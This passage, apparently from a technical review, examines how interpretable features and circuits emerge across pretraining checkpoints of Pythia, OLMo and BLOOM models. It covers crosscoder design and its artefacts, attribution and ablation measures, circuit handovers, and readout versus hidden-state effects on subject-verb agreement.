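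The team modified the basic design so that a feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its contribution there, $z_i\|d_i^t\|$, exceeds a learned threshold. The penalty uses $\tanh(z_i\|d_i^t\|)$, which levels off at 1, so a large contribution is penalized hardly more than a moderate one. Another term penalizes features active on many tokens. In the example above, the tanh penalty would give norms of 0.45 and 0.99 at the last two checkpoints, closer to the true values, but it would still give zero at step 512. Because of the threshold, absent features keep small positive norms instead of reaching exactly zero.

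These crosscoders explained about as much of the variance at each checkpoint as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone, with similar numbers of active features. Sharing one dictionary across the whole run therefore did little harm to reconstruction.

### Old features and new ones

In a random sample of 50 features, most decoder norms followed one of two patterns. Initialization features were present at step 0. Their norms dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually declined. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various times afterwards, some very late. In the first two layers of Pythia 160M, most features existed from initialization. This makes sense because early layers mainly represent the current token, and a random network preserves the token's identity.

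Ge and colleagues also measured the time from an emergent feature's first appearance to its peak, and found that some features rose steeply and others gradually. The crosscoder results therefore don't support a single answer to whether features form suddenly.

The features dated to step 1,000 could have appeared at any point after step 512, because there is no checkpoint in between. Step 1,000 also falls within Pythia's warmup, so the features might appear then because the updates have become large enough, and not because the model has reached a particular stage of learning. When *Learning to Read Out* halved the warmup of a much smaller model, with 31 million parameters, the features in its readout weights peaked no earlier, which is a little evidence against the warmup explanation.

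The two-part pattern recurred in two more Pythia 160M models with different random seeds, with a different text collection, and with only 16 of the 32 checkpoints. It also appeared in one of Stanford's GPT-2 models, where emergent features again began to rise around step 1,000. A step covers a different amount of text in each family, so the matching timing could be a coincidence, or the number of updates could matter more than the number of tokens.

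The GPT-2 model differed in that its initialization features were strongest some time after step 0. Ge and colleagues attributed this to its position embeddings, vectors that mark where a token is in the text. These were so large at first that they dominated the activations. The team scales activations to the same average length at every checkpoint, so a feature's decoder norm measures its size relative to the rest of the activation and falls when something else grows. Part of the decline of Pythia's initialization features may therefore reflect the arrival of other features.

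### Lifetimes and the choice of checkpoints

Ge and colleagues defined an emergent feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm was above 0.3. Most of these features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, with 11 of the 32 before step 1,000 and only 12 after step 10,000, so 60% of checkpoints is not the same as 60% of training.

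| When the feature is present | Checkpoints | Lifetime | Share of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 to 9,000 | 9 of 32 | 28% | 6% |
| Step 1,000 to the end | 21 of 32 | 66% | 99% |
| Step 14,000 to the end | 12 of 32 | 38% | 90% |
| Step 47,000 to the end | 8 of 32 | 25% | 67% |

A feature that forms at step 1,000 can't have a lifetime above 66%, so "above 60%" is nearly the maximum. This makes the finding stronger evidence that early features persist than it first looks. But a feature that forms at step 47,000 and never fades gets a shorter lifetime than one that exists only from step 1,000 to step 9,000. The distribution depends on both how long features last and when they form, and researchers would need to measure lifetimes in steps or tokens to separate the two.

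### A turn at step 1,000, then slow rotation

The team also compared each feature's decoder vectors across checkpoints. For most features, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. They rotated more slowly after that, and the final directions were still clearly similar to those just after step 1,000. This agrees with the drift that Xu and colleagues saw in SAEs, and also shows when the largest change happened.

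The near-orthogonality is weak evidence that features turned, though. The published averages are for emergent features, which hardly exist before step 1,000. Their vectors have almost no length before then, so their directions may be mostly noise and therefore nearly perpendicular to the later ones. These averages can't distinguish a plural feature that turned by 90 degrees from one that hadn't formed yet. The initialization features would give a better test because their vectors are long at step 0.

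Like the drift in SAE-Track, the slow rotation afterwards may partly be a rotation of the whole activation space, because Ge and colleagues don't describe aligning the checkpoints before comparing directions.

The similarity between two decoder vectors also can't confirm that they represent the same feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) trained a crosscoder on a standard model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its weights. Based on decoder norms, it classified 18,940 features as shared, but many of these had decoder vectors with a cosine near zero between the two models, and some had a cosine near −1. Models trained separately have unrelated coordinates, so low cosines don't by themselves show that the pairing is wrong. For checkpoints on either side of step 1,000, the pairing likewise has to be judged by the tokens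 that activate the feature.

### Which features come first

The team searched for familiar kinds of feature in Pythia 6.9B using rules based on each feature's 20 strongest examples. A previous-token feature had to be active after the same token in more than 80% of cases, and the most common token it was active on had to make up less than 30%. An induction feature had to be active on the second occurrence of a token in a repeated pair, but not on the first. Context-sensitive features were active on many tokens within a few specific contexts.

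Previous-token features arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction and context-sensitive features mostly came between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues link this order to the dependence of induction heads on previous-token heads. But induction heads form much earlier than the induction features did. Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens corresponds to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia, and Aoyama's formula gives an even earlier onset.

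Part of the gap may come from how the crosscoder divides up features. In Pythia 160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that were active on long passages of repeated text and helped the model continue them. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly, and each covered a different part of training. When the team searched crosscoders of various sizes for similar directions, they found almost exactly one feature for repeated text at each checkpoint after step 2,000. So the model represented repetition from about the time induction heads form, even though individual dictionary features for it appeared much later.

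The team also tested whether complicated features form later than simple ones. Claude Sonnet 4 read the ten strongest examples for each of 100 emergent features and rated the feature from 1, for a single word or token, to 5, for a theme that unites many contexts. The correlation between this rating and the step at which the feature's norm peaked was $r = 0.309$ ($p = 0.002$), so complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in timing. With 100 features, the 95% confidence interval for $r$ runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. More complex features probably do tend to peak later, but complexity alone is a poor predictor of when a feature peaks. The peak also comes late, and a feature may have been useful long before it.

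### Word statistics before features

The loss falls fastest at the start of training, when the crosscoder shows few new features forming. To explain this, Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with how often each token occurs in the text and how often each token follows another. Early in training, the predictions rapidly moved closer to both statistics, while the loss approached the lowest value that a model could reach from these statistics alone. The team therefore divides pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. Hoogland and colleagues' small language model also began by learning which token usually follows another.

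This evidence supports the first half of the account better than the second, because matching the statistics shows what the predictions look like but not how the model produces them. The early phase already has features, since single-token features exist from initialization and a model can use them to predict the next token from the current one. It also has some learned structure. By step 1,000 in OLMo 2 1B, probes for moral vocabulary were already much more accurate than on the untrained network.

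The team applied the dimensionality measure from the toy models of superposition to the decoder vectors at each checkpoint to see how the features share the available space. Total dimensionality fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia 160M, it ended near 70% of the 768 dimensions. Pythia 6.9B followed the same pattern but ended at a smaller share, which the team attributed to its smaller dictionary. They suggest that initialization features start in weak superposition and are then compressed to make room for emergent ones.

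The 70% figure is hard to interpret because dimensionality depends on vector lengths, which have a fixed meaning in the toy models, whereas each feature's scale in a crosscoder is arbitrary. For example, two features with a cosine of 0.5 have a total dimensionality of 1.6 if their vectors are equally long. If one vector is made three times as long and its feature's strengths are divided by three, the total falls to 1.28, even though the crosscoder reconstructs the same activations. Rescaling a feature changes its vectors by the same factor at every checkpoint, so the fall and rise are probably more reliable than the final level.

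### Testing features on agreement, repetition and names

Ge and colleagues then examined which features affect the model's answers on several tasks, using 1,000 examples of each task and the 98,304-feature crosscoder for Pythia 160M. The agreement tasks require the right verb form, as in "The teachers near the desk are". The induction task requires the model to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. In indirect object identification, the model should continue the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

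For agreement, they paired each sentence $x$ with an altered version $\tilde{x}$ in which the subject has the other number. They measured the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, $m$, and estimated each feature's effect as

$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(z_i(x) - z_i(\tilde{x})\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Suppose a plural feature has strength 3 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and each unit of strength raises the difference between "are" and "is" by 0.5. Its attribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The 0.5 is a derivative that depends on the feature's decoder vector at that checkpoint, so if the vector's norm is zero, the attribution is zero. To reduce the error from treating the model as linear, the team averaged the derivative over ten points between the two versions.

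In "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first, including one specialised for plural subjects. Later features marked the phrase between subject and verb, or recognised where it ended. Different later features contributed most at different points in training, so the model seems to have replaced parts of its method while performing the same task. Among the published checkpoint studies, this result comes closest to following a real version of the plural-noun feature through training, and it suggests that the feature is an early part of a mechanism that keeps changing.

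The team checked the estimates by removing features. For agreement and induction, removing a few tens of the highest-ranked features destroyed performance across checkpoints, while keeping only those features largely restored it. On the agreement task with an intervening phrase, the selected features had far larger effects than random ones. For indirect objects, removing the top features seriously hurt performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore the original performance. The comparison between the two names probably isolates only part of what this task requires.

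The ranking used each feature's average attribution over all 32 checkpoints. A feature that mattered at only two checkpoints would rank low even if it was essential there, so the ranking favours long-lived features.

### How well decoder norm tracks separability

Everything above relies on decoder norm to measure a feature's presence. Ge and colleagues tested this measure with linear probes, using a smaller crosscoder with 6,144 features for Pythia 160M. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a probe on that checkpoint's activations to predict whether the feature was active. They then correlated each feature's probe error with its decoder norm across checkpoints. The correlation averaged −0.867 over features, with a standard deviation of 0.153, so a feature's active tokens tended to be easier to separate from the rest at checkpoints where its norm was high.

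The labels for these probes came from the crosscoder itself. If a unit was active on half the plural nouns and a handful of surnames, the probe learned to predict that set, and a low error would count as a success. The test therefore supports the claim that the norm tracks how separable the unit's own tokens are, but it can't show that the unit corresponds to plurality or any other property a person would recognise. The crosscoder also calculates its labels from a weighted sum of activations at all the checkpoints, so a checkpoint that contributes heavily to that sum is bound to predict the labels fairly well.

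A correlation this strong could also mostly reflect a difference between two periods of training. Suppose the norm is low and the error high at the 11 checkpoints before step 1,000, and the reverse at the other 21. If the two groups are five standard deviations apart on both measures, the correlation is −0.85 even with no relationship within either group. The probe test is good evidence that a feature with a near-zero norm is hard to decode. It is weaker evidence that a feature with a norm of 0.8 is more separable than one with a norm of 0.6, and it can't rule out that a feature becomes decodable one or two checkpoints before its norm rises.

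Researchers could remove the circularity by labelling plural nouns by hand, training a probe on those labels at every checkpoint, and comparing the probe's accuracy across checkpoints with the norm of the best-matching feature.

### When a shared feature looks new

Crosscoders can also make a feature look specific to one source when several sources contain it. Lindsey's team compared two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet and found three distinct groups of features by relative decoder norm: shared features and those specific to each version. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a base model, Gemma 2 2B, with its chat version. They traced many of the features that seemed specific to one model to the penalty on decoder norms, which can produce them in two ways.

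One of these is called complete shrinkage. It happened to the plural feature at step 512 in the earlier table. The feature was present, but so weak that including it would have added more to the penalty than it removed from the reconstruction error, so its contribution stayed in that error.

The other is latent decoupling, in which different units represent the same feature in the two models. Suppose the plural feature has strength 3 and a true length of 1 at two checkpoints. One unit with a decoder vector at both checkpoints incurs a penalty of $3(1 + 1) = 6$. Two units, each with a decoder vector at only one checkpoint, incur a total penalty of $3 + 3 = 6$. The penalty is the same for both descriptions, but in the second one the plural feature appears to die while a new feature forms.

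To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well a supposedly chat-only feature could help to rebuild the base model's activations. They calculated the best multiplier for its chat decoder vector:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|\beta\, z(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\|^2$$

Here $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ is the base model's activation. Dividing by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near zero for a feature that only the chat model has, and near one for a feature that both models have equally. The team repeated the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error to find shrinkage, and on the reconstruction itself to find decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder classified as chat-only failed at least one of these tests.

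### Do these problems affect the Pythia results?

Ge and colleagues' tanh penalty should cause little complete shrinkage, at least for features that are active on few tokens. With their sparsity setting of 0.3, the penalty removes a single isolated contribution only if it is shorter than about 0.15. They scaled Pythia 160M's activations to an average length of about 28, so a feature would be lost only while its contribution was less than about half a percent of that length. The learned thresholds could remove somewhat larger contributions, but they started at only 0.1.

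Decoupling, where one feature is split between units, is a more serious concern. Ge and colleagues' penalty doesn't discourage it. They calculate the tanh and frequency penalties separately at each checkpoint and add them up, so two units that divide the run between them incur exactly the same total penalty as one unit that covers it all. The main pressure against splitting is the limited number of units, since, as Ge and colleagues argued, splitting wastes space in the dictionary. A larger dictionary should therefore split more features. The team found this for repeated text, where the number of units grew as the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 98,304 units.

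Splitting could affect timing considerably where it occurs. Each of the three units for repeated text starts and ends suddenly, although the model represented repetition throughout that period. Splitting therefore makes features look shorter-lived and their growth look steeper. Ge and colleagues describe it as rare and mostly confined to features that are active on many tokens. They also suggest that the tokens that activate these features really do change slightly, which would partly justify separate units. A crosscoder can represent such a change only by using separate units, because each unit has one list of strengths shared across checkpoints.

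### Remedies designed for other comparisons

Minder and colleagues' remedy is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which doesn't penalize decoder norms. It ranks every contribution in a batch by the feature's strength multiplied by the sum of its decoder norms, and keeps only the highest. A shared feature takes up one place if a single unit represents it and two if it is split, which discourages splitting. In the comparison of Gemma models, most features that this crosscoder classified as chat-only passed the tests for shrinkage and decoupling.

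With 32 checkpoints, the ranking could create a new bias toward long-lasting features. A feature with a norm of 1 at 21 checkpoints would score seven times as high as an equally strong feature with a norm of 1 at only three. Brief features might lose their places in the ranking, which would make features appear to last longer than they do.

The diagnostic test would also need to change. It uses a feature's direction in one model to explain activations in the other, which is reasonable when fine-tuning has left most directions unchanged. But directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly orthogonal, so a test across that step would give a multiplier near zero even for a feature that was present all along. A version for pretraining would have to fit a new direction at the earlier checkpoint, using only the tokens on which the feature is active.

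Other remedies have similar limits:

- Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things. Their solution, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes it, reserves some features for what the models share, gives them the same decoder vector in both, and penalizes them less. Checkpoints whose directions have rotated can't share decoder vectors in this way.
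- *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds a term to the loss for the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version, so that small changes aren't lost among shared features. It targets narrow fine-tuning, where the difference is small to begin with.
- *ChronoLens* (2026), which compares texts from different periods, relabels features whose decoder norms exaggerate how specific they are, and trains a second crosscoder as a null comparison.

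A null comparison would be particularly useful for pretraining. Researchers could take one checkpoint, make 32 copies of its activations, apply a different random rotation to each, and train a crosscoder on them. Every feature should have the same norm in every copy, so any feature that seemed to form or disappear would be an artefact.

Equal norms can also mislead. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that, in crosscoders spanning a model's layers, decoder norms were spread evenly across layers, although on average only one or two layers effectively determined when a feature was active. Its remedy is to hide random layers during training and build the encoders and decoders from fewer independent parameters. This reduced reconstruction error by 25–50% in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Gemma 2. If the same thing happens across checkpoints, one or two of them could determine which tokens activate a plural-noun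 feature for the entire run. The probe test doesn't rule this out, and none of these remedies appears to have been tested on a long series of pretraining checkpoints.

### Beyond Pythia

A crosscoder's memory and computing requirements grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so some researchers use only a few. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets, including checkpoints of Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and compared features by their effect on the model's answers. Replacing the real activations with reconstructions usually raised the loss by less than 0.2. Checkpoints that were far apart were harder to describe with one dictionary, with the loss rising by about 0.35 and more units never becoming active.

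Ge and colleagues couldn't extend their study to BLOOM, which has too few checkpoints, or to OLMo, for which they found none early enough. *Learning to Read Out* has since applied their design to the readout weights of OLMo 2 7B, with checkpoints from step 150 onwards. Most of its features emerged late, and the period of greatest change wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance. This doesn't contradict the turning point in Pythia, which was found in activations rather than readout weights. Researchers could use the same OLMo checkpoints to train an activation crosscoder on a model whose data, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule differ from Pythia's.

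## When features begin to affect the model's answers

A long decoder vector shows that a feature is present at a checkpoint, but later layers may not use it. To find out when a model starts using a feature, researchers remove it and see how the answers change. This works well on a finished model, but early in training the answers also depend on a barely trained readout, so a feature can take effect late for reasons that have little to do with the feature itself.

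### Removing one feature

Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". A convenient score is

$$m = \ln p(\text{wrong}) - \ln p(\text{right})$$

which falls as the model gets better. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in this score when researchers ablate the feature, meaning that they set its strength to zero:

$$\text{IE} = m(\text{ablated}) - m(\text{intact})$$

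Suppose the intact model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, so $m = -1.10$. Ablating the plural-noun feature changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.4, so $m = 0.29$. The indirect effect is 1.39, which is positive because the feature was helping the model predict "are".

Doing this for every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 16,384 runs per prompt and checkpoint. Integrated gradients is a cheaper estimate. Like Ge and colleagues' attribution, it averages the slope of $m$ over ten points, here between zero and the feature's strength $a$:

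$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (0 - a) \times \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{strength } = \, ka/10}$$

Averaging the slope over several points matters when an effect saturates. Say a feature has strength 3, and $m$ falls by 2 as the strength goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Ablating the feature raises $m$ by 2, but the slope at strength 3 is zero, so a single derivative there would miss the effect. The ten points run from 0 to 2.7, and the slope is $-2$ at four of them and zero at the rest, so the average slope is $-0.8$. The estimate is $-3 \times -0.8 = 2.4$, which is close enough to the true change of 2 to rank features.

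The method is fast because it shrinks all the features together, but this can make its estimates differ from the results of a real ablation. If either of two features is enough to produce "are", ablating one changes nothing, while the estimate divides the credit between them. Both numbers are correct, but ablation measures the effect of removing one feature while the other remains, and the estimate measures each feature's share of their combined effect. Singh's team found the same redundancy when they deleted induction heads one at a time.

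### Shares of an effect

Deniz Bayazit, Aaron Mueller and Antoine Bosselut used these estimates in *Crosscoding Through Time*, published at ACL 2026, to date when a feature matters. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength for all checkpoints, so a feature's indirect effect varies between checkpoints only because its decoder vector changes or because the rest of the model responds to it differently. Their measure, the relative indirect effect or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

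$$\text{RelIE}^t_i = \frac{|\widehat{\text{IE}}^t_i|}{\sum_s |\widehat{\text{IE}}^s_i|}$$

One of their features in Pythia 1B, number 6746, responds to nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" and "performance". Its share is 0.00 at 1 billion tokens, 0.18 at 4 billion and 0.82 at 286 billion. Taken at face value, these shares mean that the feature had no effect on agreement at the first checkpoint, a small effect at the second and most of its effect at the last.

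The shares don't show how large the effects are. Effects of 0, 0.11 and 0.50 would produce these shares, and so would effects of 0, 1.1 and 5.0. The shares also don't show the sign, so a feature that hurt the model at 4 billion tokens and helped it at the end would look the same as one that helped throughout.

The zero may also stand for a small effect, because the team set average effects below 0.1 to zero before calculating shares. For example, real effects of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.50 would give reported shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82, but without the cutoff the shares would be 0.13, 0.16 and 0.71. The cutoff can change the shares of weak features drastically. Effects of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.09 become shares of 0, 1 and 0, so a feature with an almost constant effect seems to have an effect at only one checkpoint.

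The team checked RelIE against real ablations. For each agreement task, they removed the ten most important features one by one and ranked them by how much more the removal hurt the later checkpoint than the earlier one. The rank correlation with RelIE averaged 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. For shares of decoder norm, it averaged 0.787 and 0.843. RelIE has an advantage here because it estimates the same quantity that the ablations measure. I find the weaker result for decoder norms more informative. Between 128 million and 1 billion tokens in Pythia, the decoder-norm correlation was only 0.316 on sentences with a distracting noun, so how strongly a feature was present did little to predict when the model relied on it.

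### Agreement in Pythia and OLMo

The study covered versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about 1 billion parameters. It tested Pythia and OLMo on 3,577 English sentence beginnings from BLiMP, such as "The octopi", where the model has to prefer "have" to "has". Each crosscoder had 16,384 features, covered the middle layer, and was trained on 400 million tokens of text.

Bayazit and colleagues plotted agreement accuracy and the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints, then chose checkpoints around the jumps. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. A smaller bend at 1 billion tokens suggested that the model learned to handle irregular plurals before it learned to handle clauses with distracting nouns. For Pythia, they chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.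 If each step counts as 2 million tokens, these are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000, and the last is the finished model. For OLMo, they chose 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens.

The features below come from the crosscoder for the last three Pythia checkpoints:

| Responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
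| Nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Plural nouns in technical writing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

According to the team, detectors for particular tokens and word endings give way to detectors for grammatical classes. OLMo changed in a similar way over a longer period but kept more of its token and word-ending detectors. The person who described each feature did not see its shares, which helped prevent them from describing features to fit the result they hoped for.

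Still, the full list of features shows this shift less clearly than the summary suggests. Nine of the features belong mainly to the finished Pythia model. Three of these respond to names, two respond to line breaks, and one has no description. Only the other three, which respond to prepositions, technical plurals and nouns formed from verbs, fit well with the claim that features become more grammatically abstract. The decline of the early word-ending detectors is clearer.

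The table makes it hard to say when the model starts using a plural-noun feature, because there are several such features and their effects peak at different checkpoints. The general one has almost all of its effect at 4 billion tokens, so the finished model may rely on narrower plural features. Alternatively, the crosscoder may have split one feature between units, which Minder and colleagues showed can happen with the standard penalty on decoder norms that the team used. The shares can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the decoder directions of the plural units across checkpoints, after alignment, might.

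### Change after accuracy levels off

Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement was about as good after 4 billion tokens as at the end of training. Most of the important features mattered at both checkpoints, but many mattered at only one, so the model kept changing how it chose verbs after it had become good at it. Ge and colleagues also found this for agreement, using a different crosscoder and more checkpoints, so I am fairly confident of it.

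It is harder to say how much changed, because the crosscoder's dictionary misses more of what the finished model uses. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end, though part of the growth across training comes from the early model having a high loss to begin with. Some late features that matter for agreement may therefore be absent from the list.

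Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they picked, and features at the earliest ones are hard to interpret. Describing features involves judgement, and some features may have no description in ordinary language. BLiMP's sentences are tidier than real text. Integrated gradients do not guarantee a causal effect, although the ablation check helps. The analysis covers only a middle layer, so it would miss features that act elsewhere in the model.

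### Features shared between languages

BLOOM's training text covers many languages, so the team could test whether a feature for agreement in English also works in French. Its checkpoints were at 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. At 6 billion, many important features worked in only one language, such as a detector for the main verb in English. Punctuation features were the main exception. Later, other features spanned several languages, including one for nouns meaning "boss" ("chief", "jefe", "chefe"). These nouns are probably prominent because the test sentences use them so often.

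The team measured sharing by counting how many of the ten most important features for each language's agreement task were the same across languages. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and was much higher by 341 billion, while accuracy changed little between 55 and 341 billion. The team describes this as language-specific features merging, but the counts are equally compatible with new shared features replacing the old ones, because nobody traced two particular features merging into one.

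Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. The features Hindi did share were mostly for punctuation and brackets. Hindi verbs sometimes agree with the object instead of the subject, and the features important for Hindi carried more information about objects and verb aspect, so there is a good linguistic reason for separate features. Another possible reason is that only about 2% of the crosscoder's training text, roughly 8 million tokens, was Hindi, and a dictionary can easily miss features that are rare in its training data. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation for Arabic, which made up 5% of the text, compared with 6% for Portuguese.

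### Circuits that outlast their parts

A feature's effect also depends on the components that carry it to the output, and those can change while the answers stay the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) published an early study of this, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched the checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for circuits, which are small sets of attention heads and neuron layers that account for a model's behaviour on a task.

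To test whether a circuit handled subject-verb agreement, researchers ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit was carrying the information that the subject was plural. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. This method can't show when a behaviour begins, because a circuit means little while the model is still performing at chance.

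Their most detailed results concern indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John that Ge and colleagues also used. Heads that copy the right name forward appeared at about 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, just before or while the models improved at the task. Individual heads later weakened or stopped copying the name and others replaced them, but the algorithm stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues concluded that analyzing a finished model provides some information about models trained for longer, though they also saw large changes in components late in training.

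*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows one of these handovers more closely. After the model learned agreement early in training, its circuit came to use fewer neurons at the subject, and the main route for number information moved from a head in layer 15 to one in layer 13. As the new head took over, most of the circuit's neurons switched to writing to it or reading from it.

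A move like this could easily make probe results misleading. If a layer-15 head brings number information to the position before the verb, a probe on that position after layer 14 detects little of it. The probe succeeds once the layer-13 head starts bringing the information instead. Number would then seem to become decodable there long after the model had learned to pick the right verb.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) traces a role that passes between three heads in layer 7. One helped early, another was prominent at step 3,000, and a third still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the result. A component can therefore help at one checkpoint and hurt at another, which a measure based on absolute values, like RelIE, would count as continued use. The number of components needed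 to recover 80% of the behaviour fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 16 at step 16,000 and 13 at the end, with a small rise to 17 on the way.

Not every study finds that circuits persist during training. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on new text and found that overlap with its original circuit for facts dropped sharply within one epoch, then kept falling. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) had described two phases in such training, in which circuits form and are then optimised. But overlap in connections can fall even when the algorithm stays the same. Suppose a circuit has 20 connections, 8 of which attach to one head. If a second head takes over exactly the same role through 8 new connections, the two versions share 12 of 28 distinct connections, or 43%.

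Ablation also needs a control, such as removing randomly chosen components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked OLMo 2 1B over ten checkpoints and found that a task's reuse of the same components was highest in the first 32 billion tokens. Accuracy on three of the tasks stayed near chance for most of pretraining, leaving little room for it to fall, so ablation mostly could not show whether the model needed those components. Late in training, when the model was good at copying colours, removing the 10% of components in the circuit did no more harm than removing a random 10%. Removing 30% did more harm than the random control, lowering accuracy to 28–30%, compared with 38–63% for random components.

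### One hidden state, two answers

Indirect effects and circuit tests both start from the model's output. The output depends on the last hidden state $h$ and on the readout, which has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$. The token's score, or logit, is $h \cdot w_v$, and both factors change during training. *Learning to Read Out*, which Matteo He and colleagues released in October 2026, separates their contributions. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are the values at a later checkpoint, the logit changes by

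$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h \cdot (w'_v - w_v) + (h' - h) \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

The terms on the right are the part due to the hidden state, the part due to the readout, and the part due to both changing together.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate represent whether the subject is singular or plural. The hidden state is $(2, 1)$ after "The keys to the cabinet" and $(-2, 1)$ after "The key to the cabinet". Early in training, the readout has the rows $(0.2, 0.1)$ for "are" and $(0.1, 0.6)$ for "is". Later in training, the rows are $(0.6, 0.3)$ for "are" and $(-0.4, 0.4)$ for "is".

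| Subject | Early logits: are, is | Early answer | Later logits: are, is | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.5, 0.8 | is | 1.5, −0.4 | are |
| key | −0.3, 0.4 | is | −0.9, 1.2 | is |

The hidden states are the same at the early and later checkpoints. A probe on the first coordinate is always right, but the early model is right only half the time because it always answers "is". Someone who used the model's answers to date the feature would therefore conclude that it appeared at the later checkpoint.

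If training had also moved the state for "keys" to $(3, 1)$, the logit for "are" would have risen from 0.5 to 2.1. Of that 1.6 increase, the change in the hidden state would account for 0.2, the change in the readout for 1.0 and the joint term for 0.4.

He and colleagues found an example in Pythia 1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model ranks "is" above "are". When they swapped in the readout from the end of training and kept the hidden state the same, "are" ranked higher. Across 320 simple subject-verb agreement prompts, the swap raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%.

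I would not rely heavily on that figure, because the gain depends on the choice of coordinates. When the team first rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%, worse than with the model's own readout. Aligning two spaces usually makes a comparison fairer, but this rotation has to fit about 50,000 rows at once and may distort the few directions that matter for "is" and "are".

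### Decodable before the output shows it

The comparison of probes with outputs is stronger. The team trained linear probes on the last hidden state to predict the right answer, then compared the probes' predictions with the model's choice between the two candidates. They also tried the readouts from other checkpoints, except the final one. In the rows below, the probe starts within 10 percentage points of chance at step 0, so its later success must come from training.

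| Task and model | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model's own answer, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own answer, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement, 1B | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Simple agreement, 6.9B | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Agreement across a phrase, 6.9B | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| Agreement across a relative clause, 1B | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |
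| "Himself" or "herself", 6.9B | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |

At step 512, a probe could decode grammatical number almost perfectly, but the models chose verbs at or below chance. For simple agreement and agreement across a phrase, the model's answers had improved by the next checkpoint, step 1,000. The delay after step 512 therefore lasted fewer than 488 steps, but its exact length is unknown. In the last row, the probe and the answers improved together, so the delay isn't universal.

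The fifth column complicates the paper's argument. If a slow readout were the only problem at step 512, a readout from later in training should have recovered the right verbs, but none of those in the sweep did. The hidden states contained grammatical number, but along a direction that the difference between "are" and "is" did not pick up in any of these readouts. So for agreement at this step, the hidden state had to change too.

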